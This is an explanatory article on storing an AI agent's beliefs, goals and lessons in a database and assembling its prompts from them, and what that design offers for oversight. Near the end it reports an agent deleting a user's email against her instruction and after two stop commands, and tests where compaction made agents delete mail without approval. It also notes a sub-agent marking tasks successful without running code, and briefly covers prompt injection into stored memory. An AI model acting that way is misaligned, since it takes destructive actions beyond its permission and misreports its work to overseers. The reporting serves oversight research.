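# Keeping an AI agent's state in a database and building its prompts from it: what this offers oversight and auditing

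## What is an agent's state, and where is it usually kept?

An AI agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, letting it use tools and work towards a goal. On each call, the model takes a prompt and returns a continuation, and the exchange doesn't change the model. If an agent seems to remember its task, its user or a mistake from an hour ago, the surrounding software, called the harness, has saved that information and put it into the prompt. The agent's state is everything that carries over from one call to the next and can affect what the agent does.

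Many agents keep their state mainly as a transcript, a running record of messages, tool calls and results that the harness resends on every call. Another design keeps the agent's beliefs, goals, rules and lessons as separate records in a database or structured files (the store), and ordinary code builds each prompt from those records. A supervisor can open the store, see what the agent is working from, and change it. It is harder to establish whether the records govern the agent's behaviour, partly because the agent may also carry state elsewhere, which someone reading the store would miss.

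### One turn of the agent loop

The model's lack of memory affects how developers call it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, its documentation for developers who use Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that each request has to contain the whole conversation so far. A newer option, still in beta, lets the server hold the conversation between requests, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request.

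*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains what this means for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

1. The harness puts together a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the file permissions and working directory, and finally the user's request.
2. The model produces some reasoning and then a tool call, in this case a request to run a shell command that prints the README.
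3. The harness runs the command. (The model cannot run anything. It only emits text that names a tool and its arguments.)
4. The harness appends the reasoning, the tool call and the command's output to the old prompt, and sends the whole thing back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes an ordinary message with no tool call in it, which ends the turn.

When the user replies, the next turn starts from the same accumulated text. Bolin concedes that the total data sent therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. OpenAI offers a way to refer to an earlier response instead of resending it, but Codex does not use this option, mainly to keep every request stateless and to serve customers who do not want OpenAI to retain their data.

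The control flow is short enough that *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints a complete loop in 18 lines of code. According to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), mainstream harnesses such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw share the same broad cycle and add compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of the transcript with something shorter when the accumulated text passes a size threshold. Most of the engineering goes into the work around the loop, which *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lists as tool execution, context management, safety enforcement and session persistence.

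The reasoning in step 2 is the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before an answer or action. Codex receives it as a readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Both go back into the next prompt, so even in this simple loop, the person running the agent cannot read everything that passes from one call to the next.

### The places where state can sit

| Place | What it holds | Can a person read it? | Can a person edit it? |
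|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | What training left in the model | No; they are billions of numbers | Only by further training, with side effects |
| Current prompt | All the text the model receives on one call | Yes, apart from encrypted items | Yes, before the call |
| Transcript | Messages, tool calls and results so far | Mostly; some vendors encrypt parts | Yes, for the readable parts |
| KV cache | Numerical results of processing earlier text | No | No; a changed prompt forces the server to recompute it |
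| Outside store | Beliefs, goals, rules, lessons, past events | Yes, if the records are text or named fields | Yes, one record at a time |

The weights are the hardest of these to change. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with the expert systems of the 1980s, which had a "Tell" operation that let a person add a fact to the knowledge base, after which the system revised what it held. A language model has no such operation. If a user tells it that Costin Bădică is the new chief executive of Google, it can use the claim for the rest of the session, but the next user gets the old answer. Making the change last means retraining some or all of the model. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works bearing on agents that keep state between sessions, adds that nobody can delete a fact from a weight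 matrix the way they can delete a row from a table. In most agents the weights stay fixed while the agent runs, although the survey covers a few research systems that update small add-on weights during a task.

A prompt is far easier to inspect, but models tend to underuse material in the middle of a long one. The prompt also doesn't show who wrote each sentence, or when, unless the harness adds labels.

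The harness can edit a transcript because it resends the history each time. Anthropic notes that earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude, though for an ordinary continuation it tells developers to pass the model's responses back unchanged. In Codex, transcripts have also become harder to read. In an early version of its compaction, the model wrote a plain-text summary that a user could check. Codex now calls a dedicated OpenAI service, which returns a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that Bolin describes as preserving the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Such an item is most likely to appear in long sessions, which an auditor would most want to read.

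The KV cache stores intermediate numbers, called keys and values, that a model computes for each piece of text in a prompt. *Inside the Codex Agent Loop* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes how the server reuses these numbers when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. In principle, the cache saves time but holds no information beyond the text, since the server can always recompute it from the text. It still affects how engineers handle state. When a user changes the working directory halfway through a session, Codex appends a new message instead of correcting the old one, because a correction would discard the cached work.

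"Outside store" covers several kinds of system, and Ding and colleagues find that they differ a good deal in what a person can do with them:

- Vector stores hold passages of text and find them by similarity of meaning. Each passage can have a known source, and anyone with access can delete it, but summaries already derived from it stay where they are.
- Knowledge graphs hold facts as relations between things. One system in the survey, Engram, records both when a fact was true and when the agent learned it, and marks outdated facts as invalid without erasing them, so a reader can ask what the store contained on a given date.
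- Event logs are append-only lists of everything that happened. Software recomputes the current state from the list, which allows an exact replay of the past.

The table leaves out the world the agent acts on. An edited file, a half-finished purchase or a login token also persists, and can change what the agent does next. For this reason, Ding and colleagues count permissions, credentials and open commitments as state. Their example is a cached credential that still grants access long after the user meant it to lapse. A store that holds only beliefs and lessons would not show that credential.

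### Templates, assembly and the two meanings of "prompt injection"

A static template is a prompt that a developer writes in advance. It stays the same on every call, except perhaps for a few slots that the harness fills in. In prompt assembly, code selects records from the store and writes them into the prompt, so the prompt changes when the records do.

The line between filling in a template and building a prompt from a store is blurry in practice. Codex fills slots in a template when it describes the user's file permissions. By contrast, *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a harness in which a single function, run afresh on every turn, gathers everything the model reads, from lasting instructions to new physical evidence. For oversight, the important difference is whether the variable part of the prompt comes from lasting records that the agent's own experience has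 changed, rather than from something like today's date.

Some developers call prompt assembly "programmatic prompt injection", which is confusing because "prompt injection" usually means an attack. The attacker places hostile text where an agent will read it, such as in a web page or an email, and the agent may follow it as an instruction. Bădică and colleagues write of "external context injection" as a normal part of building agents, while Ding and colleagues use "inject" both for a system choosing which memories to place in a prompt and for an attacker poisoning those memories. Using "prompt assembly" for the normal process and "injection attack" for the hostile one avoids the confusion.

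If hostile text gets into the store, the code that assembles prompts will pass it to the model like any other record, possibly long after the attacker's session has ended. Filtering new input does not help at that stage, because the text is already in the agent's records.

### From belief-desire-intention agents to present practice

Explicit, editable agent state is much older than language models. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture*, turned the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention into a formal logic. Their later paper, Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describes working systems. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and each of the three answers a practical need:

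- **Beliefs** hold information about the environment. An agent needs them because no single observation reveals everything. Rao and Georgeff say that this component may be "a variable, a database, a set of logical expressions", or some other data structure.
- **Desires** hold the objectives, which may conflict with one another.
- **Intentions** hold the course of action the agent has currently chosen. They exist because reconsidering everything at each step costs too much time, while never reconsidering leaves the agent following a plan that events have overtaken.

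A BDI program runs in a loop much like that of current AI agents. It reads new events, generates options, commits to some of them, executes a step, and drops goals that it has achieved or that have become impossible. Rao and Georgeff gave each attitude its own data structure, which the theory did not require, because this helps when the system must communicate with people and because they expected it to simplify building, maintenance and verification. According to Rao (1996), implementers in general used plain data structures because proving theorems in the full logic was too complex.

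An air-traffic system built with this approach, OASIS, was in trials at Sydney airport on live radar data when the 1995 paper appeared, with up to seventy or eighty agents running at once. In an air-combat simulation, replacing hand-coded FORTRAN rules with plans cut the time to change a pilot's tactics from two months to less than a day. This is an early example of readable state making an agent easier to correct.

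The labour of writing rules held such systems back. Classic knowledge bases were open to inspection but brittle, as Bădică and colleagues put it, and failed on anything their engineers had not written down. Language models removed much of that labour, but they are opaque. They also change how an agent's records affect its actions, which matters a great deal for oversight. A BDI interpreter executes the plan that an intention record specifies, so the record directly causes the action. In a language-model agent, the record becomes a sentence in a prompt, and nothing forces the model to act on it.

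*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) returned to keeping state in a database. Its simulated small town had 25 characters, all running on a version of ChatGPT. Each character had a "memory stream", a database of observations in plain English, stored with the times they were created and last used. Code ranked the entries by recency, importance and relevance, and put the highest-ranked ones in the prompt. The paper contrasted this with "first-order templates", which suit behaviour that depends only on the present situation but cope badly with a long past. A person could write a character's starting beliefs as a paragraph, which the software split into separate memories. The agents also drew broader conclusions from their observations, such as that one character was dedicated to his research, and the software stored each conclusion with pointers to the records behind it.

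A few months later, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023), usually shortened to CoALA, supplied a vocabulary for an agent's memory. Working memory is a data structure that lasts across model calls. The harness builds each prompt from part of it and parses the model's output back into it. Long-term memory divides into episodic (past experiences), semantic (facts about the world and the agent itself) and procedural (the model's weights and the agent's code). Sumers and colleagues warned that letting an agent rewrite its procedural memory is much riskier than letting it add facts, because the agent could introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions.

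*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference for agent memory but criticises it for applying the same persistence rules to facts and experiences. A research finding should stay until better evidence replaces it, whereas the memory that a user corrected the agent yesterday should fade unless it becomes a lasting habit. The criticism seems fair, and it matters in practice because a person auditing a store needs to know whether an old entry still applies or is merely left over.

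*A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) joins the two traditions. Its agent has named fields for beliefs, desires and the current intention, plus a library of plans saved to a file. The results suggest that organized state does not by itself make an agent capable. With a small open model, Qwen3-8B, the agent answered 9.4% of 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, whether or not it started with plans saved from earlier runs. The figure rose to 13.2% when the agent had several rounds per question and a success in any round counted. Lawton and colleagues mostly blame unreliable web search and poor tool use, and they report that saved plans improved the structure of the reasoning even where accuracy stayed the same.

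Research on agent state focuses mostly on retrieving and writing it. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving state and 200 with writing it, while 88 deal with auditing, 66 with forgetting and only 27 with any form of rollback. None reports how well an agent recovers after its state has gone bad, or what resources recovery takes. Ding and colleagues treat these counts as rough estimates, but their searches deliberately favoured work on governance, so the true imbalance may well be larger. Nearly all the systems they found that can roll back are agent runtimes, the layer that runs the agent's processes and uses logging and checkpointing techniques from databases and operating systems. The stores that hold an agent's memories rarely build on that layer.

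## How is a prompt assembled from stored beliefs, goals and lessons?

*Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* (Lin, 2025) compares prompt assembly in Google's Agent Development Kit, an open-source toolkit, to compiling a program. The stored history is the source code, and the prompt is the compiled output, which the software discards after the call.

Three lines of notation cover the whole cycle:

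- P = A(S, o)
- y ~ M(P)
- S′ = U(S, o, y)

S is the store and o is the new observation, such as a message, a stock count or the result of a tool call. The assembly code A turns them into the prompt P. M is the model, and ~ means that the output y is sampled at random from the model's likely outputs, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs. The update step U produces the new store S′, which the next cycle starts from.

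The letter A comes from *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), which treats a prompt as the result of applying an assembly function to separate components (instructions, outside knowledge, tool definitions, memories, current conditions and the user's request), within a limit on total length. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives nearly the same loop and notes that the update step, U, may merge duplicates, settle contradictions and delete entries as well as append them. Each output affects the store and the store affects later prompts, so one bad write can mislead the agent for many cycles.

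### A clinic's ordering agent

A hypothetical agent orders supplies for a clinic. Its database holds hundreds of records, four of which are relevant when gloves run low.

| ID | Kind | Content | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Belief | Supplier A delivers in 3 days | Email | 0.8 |
| G1 | Goal | Keep at least 200 boxes of gloves | Clinic manager | – |
| R1 | Rule | Ask before spending over $500 | Clinic manager | – |
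| L1 | Lesson | Supplier B was late last time | Delivery log | – |

On Monday morning the stock system reports a new count, along with current prices. That report is the observation o. The assembly code combines it with the four records and produces this prompt:

```
You order supplies for a clinic. Choose one action
(order, ask staff, or wait) and give a reason.

GOAL
- Keep at least 200 boxes of gloves.
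RULE
- Ask before spending over $500.
BELIEF
- Supplier A delivers in 3 days. (email; confidence 0.8)
LESSON
- Supplier B was late last time.

TODAY
- 280 boxes of gloves in stock. The clinic uses 20 a day.
- 100 boxes cost $400 from supplier A, $550 from supplier B.
- Supplier B quotes delivery in 2 days.
```

The sensible action is to order 100 boxes from supplier A. Stock will have fallen to 220 by the time they arrive, still above the minimum, and a $400 order needs no approval.

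Now suppose a nurse opens the email behind B1 and sees that three days applies only to small orders, while 100 boxes take six. She changes the 3 in the record to a 6. The next assembly gives:

```
You order supplies for a clinic. Choose one action
(order, ask staff, or wait) and give a reason.

An assembled prompt can group stored items by type. For example, it might contain the goal "Keep at least 200 boxes of gloves," the rule "Ask before spending over $500," the belief "Supplier A delivers in 6 days," and the lesson "Supplier B was late last time." The belief is listed with its source, an email, and a confidence of 0.8.

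TODAY
- 280 boxes of gloves in stock. The clinic uses 20 a day.
- 100 boxes cost $400 from supplier A, $550 from supplier B.
- Supplier B quotes delivery in 2 days.
```

If the agent waits for supplier A, stock will drop to 160. Supplier B could deliver while 240 boxes remain, but it costs more than the limit and was late last time. With one number changed, the agent should now ask a member of staff instead of making a purchase.

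The harness only changed one digit, and the model has to work out the consequences. The code doesn't prevent a model from ordering 90 boxes from supplier B for $495, which follows the rule as written.

### From the store to the prompt

The clinic's code had to pick four records out of hundreds. The usual method is similarity search. A small neural network converts the observation and each record into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the observation is a stock count for gloves, the search will probably find G1 but could easily miss R1, which mentions neither gloves nor suppliers. A careful developer would therefore put every goal and rule into the prompt and search only among beliefs and lessons.

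Searching memory for text that resembles the current request can miss information the agent needs. Du describes a user who asks "Why did that crash?" when the relevant log is two sessions old and looks nothing like the question. In *FlexA-Mem*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) note that an agent told to send money has no reason to search for its earlier login, although it will need that login. In their tests on agents that use apps, keyword matching was no better than chance at finding the details an agent needed.

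Next the code ranks the candidates and fits them to a length budget. *MARS* (2026) describes an assistant that chooses among several models. It sets the budget by taking the maximum input the chosen model accepts and subtracting room for the answer and a safety margin. If it has to fall back on another model, it packs the memories again for that model's limit, so the same store and question can produce two different prompts. *MARS* also distinguishes access from exposure. The system may have access to a large store, but the model receives only the part that the code puts in the prompt. An auditor who finds B1 in the store still has to check whether it was in the prompt.

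When stored text does not fit in the prompt, code can drop the excess, have a model summarise it, or shorten it by a fixed rule. FlexA-Mem uses a fixed rule. For each stretch of the agent's history, it keeps the raw text unchanged and has a model write one record of at most 80 words. Every prompt contains these records in time order. The rule then goes through the relevant stretches, from most to least relevant, and uses any remaining room to give each one the fullest version that fits, which may be the raw text, a verbatim excerpt or the short record alone.

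Suppose 1,000 tokens remain (a token is a word or part of a word). The first stretch needs 700 extra tokens to appear in full, which fits. The second needs 900, but only 300 are left, so a 250-token excerpt appears instead. The third stays as a short record. Anyone with the code and the store can later work out why a detail was missing from a prompt.

Xu and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks through the programming interfaces of nine apps. With prompts limited to 4,000 tokens, their agent completed 40.3% of 417 hard tasks, compared with 28.8% for the next best method, in which a model chooses which passages to expand. So a rule that people can read can perform at least as well as a model's own choice. However, most of the benefit seems to come from the short records, which a model writes. On 147 held-back tasks with the same token limit, the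 agent completed 76.2% with the records alone and 76.9% with the full system. The recovered detail mainly reduced the average number of steps, from 32.2 to 26.9.

Finally, the code turns the chosen records into text. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) gives the prompt template for a system called LLMA-Mem, which has slots for the agent's profile, its past experience, the current task and the other agents it can contact. A past episode appears as a similar task, its result and a "takeaway", and a stored procedure appears with its success rate.

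These formatting choices limit what the model can take into account. If the clinic's code left out the source and confidence of B1, the model could not distinguish a supplier's promise from a measured delivery time. The order of the material also matters, partly because it affects cost. Lin advises putting instructions and long-lived summaries first and changeable material last, so that the server can reuse its KV cache.

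### From the output back to the store

Code can file the model's text output in the right fields only if the text has a predictable structure. A schema sets that structure by listing the required fields and the type of value each one takes. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documents a feature that enforces a schema while the model is writing, by ruling out any continuation that would break it. In its example, the model turns a prospective customer's email into a record with his name, his address, the plan he wants and a true-or-false field for whether he requested a demo. The clinic could turn supplier emails into beliefs in the same way.

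A record can match its schema and still be false. The original B1 would have passed a schema check, since the field calls for a number and 3 is a number. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured both schema compliance and accuracy for 21 models. Each model filled in a schema from text passages, scanned documents or meetings, with the scans and recordings already converted to text. GPT-5.4, which had the highest overall score, matched the schema 99.3% of the time but got 79.8% of values exactly right. On meetings, no model got more than 23.7% of values right.

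The scoring was strict. "United States" counted as wrong where the answer key had "American", and so did correct items in the wrong order. Singh and colleagues also turned the models' reasoning off or set it to the minimum. An agent allowed more reasoning would probably do better, but the schema check would still not catch its remaining mistakes.

After the check, U writes to the store. If the clinic's agent orders from supplier A, code can add an order record with a number, a time and an expected delivery date. If the boxes arrive late, the lesson has to be put into words, which a model does in most systems.

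### Which parts can a person read as code?

Nobody can read M as code, and the design determines how much of A and U a person can read. Du sorts memory systems by what controls storage and retrieval. In some, fixed rules control both, which makes the system predictable and easy to debug but unable to adapt to context. In others, the model controls them by calling memory tools or following a policy learned in training.

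When fixed rules select what goes into a prompt, a developer can trace why B1 was included. Once the model fetches its own memories, part of A has in effect moved inside M. Lin describes a toolkit that supports both arrangements. Code can search the memories before the model runs, or the model can call a search tool when it detects that information is missing. The toolkit also builds each prompt in a series of named processing steps, so a developer can inspect what each step contributes.

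Even a rule-based A usually has an opaque part. Software can recompute an embedding score exactly, but nobody can tell from the numbers why two texts scored as similar. U has a larger opaque part. People can read the code that checks the schema, adds timestamps and merges duplicates, but they can't read how a model decided that an email meant "3 days".

### Springdrift, a system built around the cycle

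*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a long-running agent system whose operator should be able to trace any decision. One program, the Librarian, indexes the store. Another, the Curator, assembles the prompt, and a third, the Archivist, writes new records after the agent replies.

S consists of ten append-only stores. They hold:

- a narrative of what happened in each cycle
- threads, which group related narrative entries
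- facts
- cases, each pairing a problem with the attempted solution and its outcome
- large documents
- tasks
- "endeavours", goals that span several tasks
- emails
- readings of the agent's "affect", such as frustration, which code estimates from failed tool calls and similar events
- technical data on every cycle

Software recomputes the current state from them, as it would from any event log. In this scheme, B1 would be a fact, G1 a task or endeavour, and L1 a case. R1 would go into a separate character file, which the operator writes and the agent cannot change while running.

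The Curator fills a template whose slots have priorities from 1 (identity) to 10. Omission rules leave out parts of the template under set conditions. For example, a rule might skip the list of overdue jobs when it is empty. If the text exceeds the default budget of 8,000 characters, or about 2,000 tokens, the Curator shortens or empties the low-priority slots. It never cuts the agent's identity or the "sensorium", a block of status information that code computes on every cycle. The sensorium includes the time, scheduled jobs, recent success rate and the progress of any sub-agents.

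In Brady's list of assembly steps, the Curator inserts relevant cases but only a count of the stored facts, and the model reads individual facts by calling a memory tool. The lesson about supplier B could therefore reach the clinic's prompt automatically, while the belief about supplier A would probably reach it only if the model looked it up. The assembled text is also a modest share of what the model reads. In one cycle that Brady describes, the model read 40,756 tokens over six calls. Even if the harness had sent a full 2,000-token preamble with each call, those preambles would have made up less than a third of the total.

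To choose cases, the software adds up six weighted scores and takes at most four cases:

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning (embedding) | 0.40 |
| Matching words in an index | 0.25 |
| Matching fields | 0.10 |
| Same domain | 0.10 |
| Past usefulness | 0.10 |
| Recency | 0.05 |

Past usefulness is (successes + 1) / (retrievals + 2), so a new case starts at 0.5. A case that helped ten times out of ten scores 0.92, and one that failed all ten times scores 0.08. After weighting, this difference changes the total by only about 0.08, so a case that has always failed can still outrank a successful one if it is more similar. In a test with 800 synthetic cases, 95.6% of the cases retrieved this way were relevant, compared with 92.0% for similarity of meaning alone. Brady cautions that the test counted shared keywords as part of relevance, which favours a method that matches words.

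Confidence in a fact halves every 30 days. The formula is c(t) = c(0) × 2^(−t/30), with t in days, so the 0.8 on B1 becomes 0.4 after 30 days. The software applies the formula when it reads the fact and does not change the stored 0.8. A prompt can therefore change even if nobody has edited the store. If the clinic's code omitted beliefs below 0.5, B1 would drop out of the prompt after about three weeks.

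The decayed number is better read as a rough signal that somebody should check the fact again than as a probability. The passing of a month does not make it more likely than not that supplier A has changed its delivery time, and a supplier's address goes out of date more slowly than a stock count. Decay also complicates the system's rule for contradictions, which keeps the more confident of two facts with the same key. If the software compares stored values, a new fact at 0.6 loses to an old one at 0.8. If it compares decayed values, the new fact wins once the old one is more than about 12 days old.

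Saving new records to the database takes two model calls. In the first, a model writes a plain-text reflection on what worked and what failed. In the second, it turns the reflection into structured records, and code checks them against a schema and calls the model again if they fail. Both steps happen after the agent has replied, so if the next message arrives quickly, its prompt could be built before the last cycle's records exist.

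Springdrift also screens inputs, tool calls and finished replies. It multiplies the importance of each feature of concern by its severity, adds up the products and divides by the maximum possible total. In one example, an email containing internal web addresses and system terms scores 64 out of 125, or 0.51, just above the 0.50 at which the email agent must reject. People can follow the arithmetic, but when the full check runs, a model supplies the severity ratings. The email would have scored 0.47, below the threshold for automatic rejection, if the severity rating for the web addresses had been 3 instead of 4.

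The evidence for all this is thin. It comes from one instance with one operator over 23 days, and the system ran on 19 of them. Brady ran no tests with individual components removed, and calls the evidence illustrative. The log has 494 narrative entries, 77.5% of them marked as successes, but the system assigned those marks itself. When the agent reviewed five jobs it had given to its coding sub-agent, it found that four had come back marked as successful although the sub-agent had run no code.

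Some of the failures affected the records. One bug left cycles marked as pending with zero tokens used, even though their tools had run and returned data. Another let a sub-agent's questions enter the main agent's input as though the operator had typed them. A badly calibrated output check also blocked every reply for several hours. The agent diagnosed the first two problems by inspecting its own history, which is some evidence that the records were useful. Those episodes are among five that Brady picked as showcases after a keyword search turned up 98 candidate entries.

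The trial was also too short to test how the memory ages. A fact stored at 0.8 on the first day would have fallen to 0.47 by the last day, less than one half-life later. By default, the Librarian loads only the last 30 days of records when it starts, so the trial could not show what happens to older facts.

### An explicit belief-desire-intention design

The agent that Lawton and colleagues built at the University of Utah instead relies on the model for much of the choosing. It has two kinds of beliefs. Schema beliefs describe the type of problem, such as "task requires computing a ratio". Ground beliefs hold particular values, each with a name and a source. For example, a ground belief labelled B1 could have the name "delivery_time", the value 3, the unit "days" and the source "email". The format has no field for confidence or date.

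The agent works through seven phases:

1. **Perceive.** The model extracts beliefs and a desire from the user's message.
2. **Formalise.** The model turns the desire into an intention, with a condition for when it is complete.
3. **Deliberate.** The model picks a matching plan from the library, or writes a new one.
4. **Execute.** The model carries out the plan's steps, using tools such as web search.
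5. **Verify.** The harness checks the result of each step.
6. **Satisfy.** The harness checks whether the whole intention is complete, and if not, returns to phase 3.
7. **Review.** After every three intentions, the model keeps, rewrites or removes plans in the library.

To choose a plan, the harness puts the intention, the schema beliefs, the names of the ground beliefs and the entire plan library into one prompt, and the model picks the matching plan. This was workable with the 52 plans in the tests, but a clinic with years of collected plans would need a way to rank them first.

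Code does more in the checking phases. To decide whether a step succeeded, the harness tests a condition and ignores the model's own report. About 90% of these conditions have the form "ground belief X is known", and the harness looks for a belief with that name. The others go to a small logic program or, failing that, to a model for judgement. Lawton and colleagues point out that the name check uses no tokens and that a model cannot hallucinate its result, but the stored value can still be wrong.

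One test question asked how many thousand hours the runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the distance to the Moon. In one run, the agent searched for the speed of light instead of his marathon pace and answered 0.00036 instead of 17. The check would still pass if the speed of light were stored under the expected name.

A new ground belief replaces any old one with the same name. In the paper's example, the distance to the Moon and Kipchoge's speed are both called "target_entity", so one would replace the other. Ground beliefs are also temporary, so the clinic's agent would begin each session without B1. Only plans persist between sessions, with counts of how often each was used and how often it succeeded. R1 would have no field of its own, because the policy layer, the store of versioned beliefs and the human approval step are left for future work.

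| | Springdrift | Utah agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing records | Code ranks cases; the model looks up facts | The model picks from the whole plan library |
| Checking output | Schema check with retries, plus safety scores | Mostly a search for a belief's name |
| Writing back | A model writes records; code appends them | A model writes beliefs and plans; code replaces beliefs by name |
| Lasting between sessions | All ten stores | Plans only |

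*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes that a model may suggest beliefs and draft plans, but that the surrounding software should adopt them only under explicit rules, for instance after a feasibility check or a person's approval. Neither system fully achieves this. Both put code between the model's proposal and the store, but their tests for new beliefs and records mostly check form, such as a valid schema or an expected name, and the mistaken B1 would have passed either system's tests. A stricter rule for the clinic might hold a supplier's promise at low confidence until a delivery of that size had confirmed it.

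## What changes compared with a fixed template or a running transcript?

The clinic's ordering agent could run without a database. A developer could give it fixed instructions, or resend the whole conversation so far on every call. Either is easier to build than a database with code to write, rank and retire its records, and for some jobs either would be the better choice.

### Four ways to build the same agent

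Four designs could handle the same Monday morning, with 280 boxes of gloves in stock and a wrong belief about supplier A's delivery time. In the simplest, the developer writes the 200-box minimum, the $500 rule and the 3-day delivery time into one fixed text, and the stock report arrives as a separate message. A template with slots fills in the delivery time, prices and stock count from a spreadsheet on each call. Adding a transcript puts earlier messages in the prompt, so supplier B's late delivery is there, mixed in with everything else anyone typed. Full assembly is the version already described, with B1, G1, R1 and L1 in a store.

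| Design | What has versions | What a person can query | Correcting "3 days" | What tests can cover | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | The whole prompt, as one file | The text itself, with no history | Edit the file and redeploy it | The exact instructions used on every call | Lowest; the server can reuse cached work |
| Template with slots | The template, plus slot values if the harness logs them | Logged slot values | Fix the spreadsheet | The template with typical and extreme values | Low and steady |
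| Template plus transcript | The template; the transcript only grows | Text search through past messages | Add a message; the old claim usually stays | Sample conversations | Rises with length until compaction |
| Assembly from a store | The assembly code and each record | Records by type, source or date | Change one record | The code and sample stores, but few of the possible prompts | Limited prompt length, plus the work of maintaining the store |

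The fixed text has an advantage for oversight because it is short enough for the clinic manager to read in full before the agent goes live, and the model then receives exactly the instructions she approved. Assembling the prompt from a database removes this advantage, because nobody will have read most of the possible prompts before the model acts on them. If the code picks four lessons from a list of 40, there are 91,390 possible selections, and changing beliefs and decaying confidence scores add more variation.

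Developers can regain some of that assurance by testing properties of the prompt instead of its exact wording. For example, the harness could block any prompt that lacks R1 or gives two delivery times for one supplier. Such checks only catch problems their author anticipated, so they could miss two lessons that are sensible separately but misleading together.

Reviewing a prompt also shows only what the model will read. The clinic's $500 rule has no matching control in the harness. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite research that found no matching control for 84–96% of the security rules in the instruction files that agents load from a workspace.

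A fixed template is probably the safer choice for an agent that answers one kind of question and needs no memory of previous days. It suits the clinic less well because delivery times change, and the template will give the old figure until a developer edits it.

### What the extra structure costs

*Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines* (Asthana, DeLuca and Patel, 2026) compares three versions of a task run at IBM Research, which was to find out why a payment service had crashed. The first version put everything in a single prompt, and the second split the work into five stages in a fixed order. The third added a store to the same five stages. Each stage read only the saved results it needed, and code checked each output against a schema before saving it. All three versions found the right cause in all ten runs.

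| | Single prompt | Fixed stages | Stages with a store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in a normal run | 904 | 2,553 | 2,716 |
| Seconds in a normal run | 10.4 | 22.8 | 28.8 |
| Tokens to recover from a failure in stage 3 | 904 | 1,632 | 436 |

With a store, the harness repeats only the failed stage, because it has already saved the earlier results. Asthana and colleagues emphasise how few tokens this recovery takes, but compared with the single prompt, the store adds 1,812 tokens to every run and saves 468 per failure. A run would need about four failures for the savings to offset the added tokens. Only 2 of 100 stage runs failed naturally, and the researchers caused the failures in the table by removing a required field.

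A better reason to use the extra tokens is that a person can open the saved result of any stage, correct a wrong diagnosis and restart from there. The test was also small. It used GPT-4, now a very old model, and the input nominally held 84,000 records, but a 904-token run can't have included more than a small extract of them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the design handles the large inputs it is meant for.

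Evidence on accuracy comes from a company testing its own proposal on its own benchmark. *Beyond Conversation* (Liotta, 2025) describes an architecture from Parslee that builds each prompt from current facts and marks replaced facts as invalid without deleting them. With GPT-5.2, the architecture got 80.3% of decisions right, compared with 72.1% for a running summary and 60.7% for replaying the transcript. With Claude Opus 4.5, its lead over replay was much smaller (58.2% compared with 53.0%), and a version without the validity tracking did better than both, at 62.9%.

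The benchmark also gives the system an explicit signal whenever one fact replaces another, though in practice noticing the replacement is often the hard part. Even with this signal, outdated facts reappeared in answers more often with the assembled prompts (34.4%) than with the replayed transcript (24.6%) on GPT-5.2, although the assembly code leaves such facts out. Part of this may be a flaw in the measure, since an agent with no memory scored 19.7%.

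### How transcripts lose instructions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that she added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting anyway and continued after she had told it twice to stop. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her post: "I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb." She had first tried the agent on a small test inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her explanation that the agent lost her instruction to wait when the harness compacted its context.

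That is Yue's own diagnosis, but the same thing happens in controlled tests. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a similar request to an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b and repeated the session 100 times. Before compaction, the agent never deleted anything. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent a message such as "continue". The agent then deleted email without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction.

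Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number to 13. It didn't reach zero, perhaps partly because a summary can change the task as well as omit the limit on it. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional mail and spam, although the user had only asked for suggestions.

Wang and colleagues then planted 15 different constraints in long histories of chat, tool use and web research. One told the assistant to draft emails but never send them. On average, 17% of the constraints remained after compaction, with a range of 0% to 98% across 24 combinations of compaction method and type of history. The six combinations that used GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50%, while the other 18 averaged 6%. Even the best compactor's results varied widely between types of history. GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's summarising prompt, which has a heading for constraints, kept 98%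 of them in research histories and 6.7% in chats.

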